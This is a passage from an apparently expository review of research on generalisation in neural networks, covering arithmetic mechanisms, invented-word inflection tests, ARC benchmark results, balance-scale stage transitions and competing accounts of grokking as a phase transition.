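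Such a collection differs from a rule partly in its coverage. The wave circuit for modular addition also adds up signals that each fit several wrong answers, but its signals apply equally well to every pair of numbers. The units in the language models sometimes stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units on average, so a shortage of units did not cause the errors. The units' combined contribution to the right answer's score was a little smaller on those problems.

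Nikankin and colleagues traced how the collection develops by examining Pythia at intervals from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of units formed gradually, and disabling the relevant ones damaged arithmetic at every stage. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that these units replaced. This is evidence that fairly general behaviour can develop without a late switch between mechanisms. But the model could already do arithmetic well at step 23,000, so the experiment cannot show whether the ability first appeared suddenly.

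The result may also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process digits separately might work differently. Satariyan and colleagues later found signs of a carrying procedure in a transformer that multiplied numbers written as separate digits, which suggests that transformers can also do arithmetic without relying on narrow patterns.

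### Invented words

Psychologists test whether speakers know a grammatical rule by asking them to inflect invented words, such as "wug", which they cannot have memorised. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used this test to reopen the debate about the English past tense. They trained a network that reads and writes verbs one sound at a time. It got 98.9 per cent of held-out regular verbs right, whereas Pinker and Prince had estimated that Rumelhart and McClelland's network preferred the correct form for only about 67 per cent of verbs. When it got a held-out irregular verb wrong, it always added the regular ending, producing forms like "throwed" that children also use.

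Kirov and Cotterell then compared the network with people on invented verbs. For the past tense of "rife", people might say "rifed" or "rofe". The network's probabilities correlated with how often people produced each form, at 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The correlations for a program that learns explicit rules were 0.35 and 0.36.

This advantage did not hold up well. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022) describe a replication by Corkery and colleagues in which the correlations varied greatly between random seeds and were typically no higher than the rule program's. In Wiemerslage and colleagues' own experiments, a transformer came closest to people's ratings of invented English verbs, with correlations of 0.58 for both regular and irregular forms, against 0.50 and 0.49 for the rule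 program. It also matched people's ratings of invented German plurals better than older networks did, though it still used some endings differently from people. Across all the networks and types of word they tested, higher accuracy on real words was not associated with closer agreement with people.

A network can also extend a different pattern from the one people extend. In Spanish, the verb "poner" has the stem "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and throughout the subjunctive ("ponga", "pongas"), but not in other present-tense forms such as "pones". Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five types of transformer on real verbs. Three of them learned that these forms share a stem, even when only a tenth of the training verbs followed the pattern. With invented verbs, they extended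 the special stem across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form, whereas Spanish speakers extended it mainly to the "I" form. The transformers trained on only 232 verbs at a time, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-J used "-ity" or "-ness" to turn invented adjectives into nouns. They compared its choices with those of two programs that had learned from the same text, one by forming rules and the other by analogy with stored words. For adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", which follow a regular pattern, the two programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well, so correct answers on regular words are no evidence that a model uses a rule.

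The programs differed on less regular adjectives. For "pepulative", the rule program chose "-ity", but GPT-J preferred "-ness", apparently because the similar word "manipulativeness" is much more common in its training text than "manipulativity". On adjectives in "-ous", the best analogy program matched GPT-J 70 per cent of the time and the best rule program 66 per cent. On adjectives in "-ive", the difference was too small to separate the two. These margins are modest, and both programs fail to predict about 30 per cent of GPT-J's choices. Stronger evidence for analogy comes from regular words, where GPT-J's preferences still depended on how often each word occurs, which would not happen if it applied a rule uniformly.

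The amount of text available in a language may matter too. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The size of a language's community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did.

### Inferring new rules

Many of these failures come from small or older networks, and current models are much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The ARC tests measure this ability. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small game-like environments without instructions, so the solver must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

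*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a result that ARC Prize verified. The perfect score came from a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent.

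These scores are strong evidence that training can produce a broad ability to find and apply new rules. They do not show how a model does this, or whether it uses one general procedure or many narrower ones. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, raise the same problem about grammar tests made of sentence pairs, like the one Chen and colleagues used on BERT. Networks often exploit accidental statistical cues in a test set, so a model may pass without having learned the grammatical principle being tested.

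Finding relevant information inside a model also doesn't show that the model applies a rule. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds that the sound feature behind the choice between "a" and "an" lies along a single direction in the numbers that represent each token. A model might still rely on memorised preferences for familiar words, so the paper proposes testing whether the model's choice of article changes between invented tokens that differ only along that direction.

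He and colleagues give the clearest example of transformers that score similarly but use different mechanisms. They gave one transformer extra practice questions in which the reserved facts appeared only as the second step. Its accuracy on the test questions rose late, as in grokking, but they could not find the intermediate answer in its middle layers. It scored about as well on the original facts as the transformers that did work through the intermediate answer. When He and colleagues then taught it new facts, it memorised them but did not learn to combine them with the old ones.

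## Whether the change is a true discontinuity

A steep curve alone can't show that a change is discontinuous, so researchers have used two kinds of test. Psychologists took theirs from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump between stable states when conditions change gradually. Physicists check whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

### Signs of a jump

Van der Maas and Molenaar applied catastrophe theory to child development in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992). Psychologists studying the balance scale used a version called the cusp model, in which a quantity x settles where

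x³ = bx + a

When b = 3 and a rises slowly from −3, x starts near −2.1, climbs gradually to −1, and jumps to 2 when a reaches 2. If a then falls, x stays on the upper branch until a reaches −2, when x drops from 1 to −2. It never settles between −1 and 1. If b is zero or negative, x rises and falls with a without jumping.

This gives five signs of a discontinuity, which psychologists call catastrophe flags. Scores should form two clusters, with few between them. Some learners should jump suddenly from one cluster to the other. They should switch back at a different point from where they switched forward (hysteresis). Raising b should push the clusters further apart.

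### The balance-scale test

Jansen and van der Maas looked for these flags in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). The two rules come from the psychologist Robert Siegler. A child using Rule I considers only the number of blocks on each side of the beam. A child using Rule II also considers distance, but only when the numbers are equal. When both sides have the same number of blocks at different distances, a child using Rule I says the beam will balance, while a child using Rule II says the side with the more distant blocks will fall.

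The researchers tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 with pictures of such beams. To look for jumps and hysteresis, they used nine items with equal numbers of blocks. The difference in distance rose from one step to five and then fell back to one. Three patterns of answers matter here:

- In a sudden jump, the child starts to answer correctly as the difference grows and continues to do so down to the smallest difference.
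- In hysteresis, the child goes back to "balance", but at a smaller difference than the one that prompted the first correct answer.
- In the Maxwell pattern, the child switches forward and back at the same difference. This is not a catastrophe flag, because a child who simply notices large differences more easily than small ones would produce it.

Schapiro and McClelland report that 26 children showed a sudden jump, 7 showed hysteresis and 11 showed the Maxwell pattern. About a third of the children gave Rule I answers throughout, and another third gave Rule II answers throughout. Scores on other parts of the test formed two clusters, with relatively few scores between them. The fifth flag was absent, because using five blocks on each side instead of one did not separate the clusters further.

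Four of the five flags were present, but the evidence for jumps was weak. Nine children also showed a sudden jump on a control test in which only the shade of the blocks changed, so some of the 26 may have changed their answers just because they had seen several similar items. Three of the seven cases of hysteresis were shifts of only one step.

### A network that fails the test and then passes it

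Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's balance-scale simulations and used tests from catastrophe theory to look for stage transitions in the network's performance. They found no evidence of such transitions, and concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the evidence of them found in children.

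*Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) gave similar evidence. Its method, which sorts learners into a limited number of response types, fitted the answers of 484 school pupils but not those of McClelland's network. Schapiro and McClelland object that the method assumes learners fall into discrete types.

They then tested the original network on the items Jansen and van der Maas used. Although the network had no explicit rules, its scores formed two clusters with a partial gap between them. It showed the Maxwell pattern in 91 of 560 test sessions, but no sudden jumps or hysteresis.

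The network's weights stayed fixed during each test and it had no memory of earlier items, so nothing would have made it respond differently to a difference of two steps on the way up than on the way down. It would therefore have failed this part of the test even if its training had contained a real discontinuity.

Schapiro and McClelland therefore made two changes to the network during testing. First, they added a little random noise to the total input of its units. Second, they let it adjust how strongly it attended to blocks and to distance. They did this with a number g, called the gain, in the formula for a hidden unit's output:

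output = 1/(1 + e^(−g × total))

A unit with a total of 1 gives 0.73 when its gain, g, is 1 and 0.88 when g is 2, so a higher gain makes its response more definite. The block units shared one gain and the distance units shared another. After each item, the researchers treated the network's answer as correct and adjusted both gains to bring the outputs closer to it. After the answer "left falls", for example, the target outputs became 1 and 0. A network that had just responded to a large difference in distance could then become more sensitive to smaller ones. The gains returned to 1 before the next test session.

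| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Maxwell | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children, at broadly similar rates. Its training was unchanged, so the new flags came entirely from what happened during the test.

The network's jumps were nearly all small. In about 82 of 87 cases, it got only the first and easiest-to-miss difference wrong and then answered correctly throughout. Half of the children's jumps were also of this kind. But 11 children first answered correctly only at a difference of four or five steps and then kept answering correctly, which the network never did. Children also made larger leaps between two versions of another test. Of those who started at the Rule I score and improved, 37 per cent went straight to the Rule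 II score, compared with 11 per cent for the network. The network matches the children well overall, but it does not account well for those who changed most.

These results make the flags much weaker tests of discontinuity. Jansen and van der Maas had treated hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuity, but a network with graded sensitivity to distance can also produce hysteresis. Schapiro and McClelland infer from the small size of most shifts that their network changed continuously. Feedback from answers to attention can in principle create two stable states, so a mathematical analysis of the gains would strengthen their argument. Even if the feedback did create two stable states, the jump between them would happen during the few minutes of the test, not in the much longer process of learning about balance.

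The flags are also little help in choosing between theories, because an all-or-nothing model and a graded one can both produce them. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (Van Rijn and colleagues, 2003) proposed a model in which a child either retrieves the idea of distance from memory or does not use it at all. According to Schapiro and McClelland, this model can also produce sudden jumps, hysteresis and the Maxwell pattern, depending on how much each retrieval helps the next. The frequencies and sizes of these patterns are more useful for comparing theories, but Van Rijn and colleagues did not check their model's against the children's.

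### When a steep curve counts as a phase transition

Physicists face a similar problem, because every measurement on a finite system gives a smooth curve. Suppose a system of N parts can be in one of two states, and a control setting u makes the second state more likely as follows:

probability of the second state = 1/(1 + e^(−Nu))

To take this probability from 10 to 90 per cent, u has to rise by 0.44 with 10 parts but by only 0.0044 with 1,000. The curve is smooth at both sizes, but it approaches a vertical step as N grows. In a smooth crossover, the curve would stop getting steeper at some size.

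Finite-size scaling is the standard way to tell a true discontinuity from a steep but smooth change. A researcher repeats an experiment at many sizes and checks whether, as size increases, the change sharpens, settles at one value of the control setting, and shows growing fluctuations around that value. To apply this to grokking, the researcher has to decide what counts as size, what to vary and what to measure.

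### Grokking at different sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and treated the modulus p as the system size. They kept the network the same throughout because changing its width or depth would give them a different kind of system. The main experiment covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training shares, from 15 to 80 per cent of the addition table, with 50 seeds for each combination.

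They measured the network's hidden activity on held-out pairs rather than its accuracy. Before a network forms waves, this activity varies in many directions, and afterwards a few directions account for most of the variation. The measure is

m = log(variation in the five strongest directions / variation in all the others)

The value of m is 0 when the five strongest directions account for half the variation, and 2.2 when they account for 90 per cent. Bi and colleagues averaged m over roughly the last 1,000 training steps of each run.

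As p increased, the change from low to high m took place over a narrower range of training shares. To find a common boundary, they calculated for each share

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²)

where the averages run over the seeds. U has no units, so at a real transition the curves for different moduli should cross at about the same share. They crossed near 39 per cent. A second experiment used six moduli from 149 to 397 and 11 closely spaced shares, and put the crossing near 41.8 per cent. The crossings were also closer together, with a spread of 1.9 percentage points instead of 5.7.

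Bi and colleagues then examined how much m varied between seeds. In a smooth crossover, the peak of this variation should level off as p grows. They compared a curve that levels off with one that keeps growing as a power of p. The growing curve fitted better on AIC, a standard measure of fit, by 11.4 points in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. A difference of ten points is usually considered strong evidence.

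This is the most careful test of the phase-transition claim so far, but it rules out only one smooth alternative, a curve that rises fastest at the start and then flattens. That curve would also fit badly if the peak grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off above p = 397, which would not be a phase transition. The moduli span less than a factor of eight, so the peak could easily level off beyond the range tested.

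The boundary also depends somewhat on the method. Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings from what they judged to be the main group. In an earlier analysis of the same sweep, the boundary was 41.1 per cent for addition (instead of 39), 46.5 per cent for subtraction and 43.1 per cent for multiplication.

Unequal training may have affected the result too. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At a training share of 40 per cent, that allows more than 13,000 passes through the data when p is 53, but only about 320 when p is 397. Networks take much longer to generalise near the smallest workable share, so the boundary may partly reflect which runs generalised within the step limit.

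Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition. In a first-order transition, such as water boiling, two distinct states coexist and the system jumps between them. In a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, the state changes without a jump, but the change still becomes singular in an infinitely large system.

The lowest value of U can help distinguish a continuous transition from a first-order one. If every seed gives the same m, U is 2/3. If one seed in ten has a high m and the rest are near zero, U is about −2.3. A strongly negative minimum therefore suggests two coexisting states. In the first experiment, the minimum extrapolated to about zero for very large p, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the second, it extrapolated to −0.67, which favours a first-order one. But the seeds' scores formed a single cluster at the largest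 moduli, unlike the runs in long addition, which split into successes and failures. A few extreme seeds can also lower U without forming a second cluster, because U uses fourth powers.

Estimates of how fast the boundary sharpens were also unstable. Estimates of one exponent that physicists use to classify transitions ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which pair of moduli the researchers compared.

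The experiment varies the share of the table and compares networks at the end of training. The results suggest that, when p is large, a slightly larger share can produce a very different final network, but they do not show that any one network changes discontinuously during training. Each point on the curve comes from separate runs, and a network just above the boundary could still form its waves gradually over thousands of steps.

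### Size and training time together

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, did follow the same quantity through training, in networks of several sizes, from 20 to 500 hidden units, that learned exclusive-or. At intervals during training, Wang placed the gradients for all the weights on an artificial graph and let the largest ones spill over to their neighbours, which could set off further spills. The size of the largest cascade grew roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights.

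For random slopes, D was about 1. In the trained networks, it rose from about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to about 1.20 afterwards. Increasing the number of weights from 81 to 2,001 would therefore make the largest cascade about 18 times as large before the jump and 47 times as large after it.

D rises continuously through 1, although Wang calls the crossing a phase transition. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and Wang trained and tested on all four, so the jump in accuracy isn't grokking in the usual sense.

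*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), a related study, did examine delayed generalisation, but found that D fell from 1.12 to 0.92 instead of rising. In both studies the slopes change in some way when accuracy rises, but because D can cross 1 in either direction, it is weak evidence for a single kind of transition.

### A first-order transition in theory

The strongest theoretical case for a real jump comes from Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They studied networks trained with added noise until the distribution of their weights stopped changing. In one task, the target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a cubic function of the same sum. Let Φ be how closely a hidden unit's weights match that sum. In a large network with d inputs, the probability of finding a unit at Φ is roughly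 proportional to

e^(−d × S(Φ))

so nearly all units sit where the function S is lowest. At first its only lowest point is Φ = 0, where a unit ignores the target. When the researchers reduce the noise or add examples, new low points develop near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. Once these are as low as the one at zero, units start to appear there. A unit that changes state has to go from about 0 to about 1, because the values in between are extremely unlikely.

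A true first-order transition among the units can occur while the network's answers improve gradually. As some units align with the target, the remaining error shrinks, which reduces the advantage of aligning. This keeps the low points for aligned and unaligned units level, so the two kinds coexist, like droplets in water vapour. Their proportions shift gradually as conditions change, until every unit has aligned. In the calculation for addition modulo 401, the network's error starts to fall when the noise setting drops to 0.227, and is only 30 per cent lower when the mixed stage ends at 0.175. The error curve has a sharp corner at each of these points but no vertical drop.

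Experiments on the cubic task supported the theory. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each scale, and the change in what the networks had learned became sharper as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples increased together. With 150 inputs, the networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a model with fixed features would need about half a million.

But the theory is about noise, width and the number of examples, not training time. Its main approximation also assumes so much data that training and test performance no longer differ, which removes the delay that defines grokking. To address this, Rubin and colleagues trained networks of three widths on only 600 examples. As they reduced the width from 2,800 hidden units to 700, the new low points appeared, and the test loss of the narrowest networks fell sharply late in training. This links the transition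 to delayed generalisation, but it does not show that the late fall within a run is a first-order transition.

### The search for a barrier

In a first-order transition, a barrier usually separates the two states, because the states between them are rare or have a higher loss. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a barrier in a one-layer transformer trained on half of the addition table modulo 67. They estimated how many weight settings, within fixed limits, produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The entropy is the logarithm of this number. If such a barrier separated memorised solutions from general ones, the entropy would dip at intermediate test accuracies.

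Zhang and colleagues found no dip, either for addition or for the harder operation x² + y. At low training loss, weight settings that generalise were far more numerous than those that only memorise, and the most common accuracy changed continuously with the loss. Ordinary training still spent a long time among the rarer, memorising solutions. They compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves and then relaxes slowly towards a more stable state. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts this account and describes the generalising solutions as accessible throughout the delay.

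The results of two interventions are consistent with the comparison. Keeping the overall size of the weights constant largely removed the delay, and training then stayed close to the most common solutions at each level of loss. An experimental optimiser that steers training towards less-explored levels of loss also nearly eliminated the delay, though the weights kept growing.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that their results overturn the first-order account. They studied a different network from Rubin's and described its state by test accuracy, not the alignment of individual units. Their map, which has only loss and accuracy as coordinates, can also fail to show barriers, since two networks with the same loss and accuracy may have very different weights. Still, their result makes it unlikely that this transformer has to pass through a rare intermediate accuracy to generalise.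 Bi and colleagues think their common boundary fits a phase transition better than a general slowdown, but slow relaxation concerns how the network changes over time, which their experiment did not track.

### Escape by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the delay comes from real hysteresis. They studied three-layer linear networks with a penalty on the squared weights. For a pattern of strength s in the data, learned so far to strength u, the penalised loss is

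(s − u)²/2 + (3β/2) × u^(2/3)

where β sets the size of the penalty. For s = 0.8 and β = 0.2, this gives:

| Learned strength u | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.014 | 0.326 |
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.065 | 0.310 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.213 | 0.233 |

A network that has learned none of the pattern must pass through a slightly higher total loss to reach a much lower one. Gradient steps alone would push it back, so it needs noise to cross this barrier. The barrier causes hysteresis. A network that has learned the pattern keeps it until the penalty β reaches about 0.35, while one that hasn't can stay trapped at much smaller values of β. Two-layer linear networks have no such barrier.

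Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped a network by training it under a penalty strong enough to remove the weaker of two patterns, then reducing the penalty and continuing training. The network stayed without that pattern for about 5,500 passes through the data, then learned it abruptly. A network that had lost both patterns took more than 10,000 passes. But networks that started from random weights learned both patterns in about ten passes. The mechanism can therefore produce a long delay, but these experiments don't show that it does so in ordinary training.

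In another run, they trained an already trapped network on only 25 examples, and its test error fell sharply after about 1,500 passes. This looks more like grokking, but a linear network could not memorise these noisy examples, and its training error fell along with its test error.

If noise drives the escape, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner tested five learning rates at one batch size, and a straight line accounted for 99.1 per cent of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lower learning rates lengthen the wait even without a barrier. If the waiting time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line would still account for about 91 per cent of the variation across the same five rates.

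The reported penalty for these runs is β = 0.32, although one caption gives 0.03 for the trapping runs. By the formula above, the learned state has the lower total only when β is below about 0.295. At 0.32 the trapped state should have had the lower total, so the formula does not explain why noise moved the networks out of it permanently.

The prediction that noise shortens the wait also conflicts with Sahasrabudhe's plateau experiment, in which noisier training took longer to escape. Both can be right, because that plateau was a saddle point with a downhill path available, whereas a network at a barrier needs noise to get across. Changing the batch size in a standard grokking task would help to tell the two cases apart, since it changes the noise without changing the learning rate.
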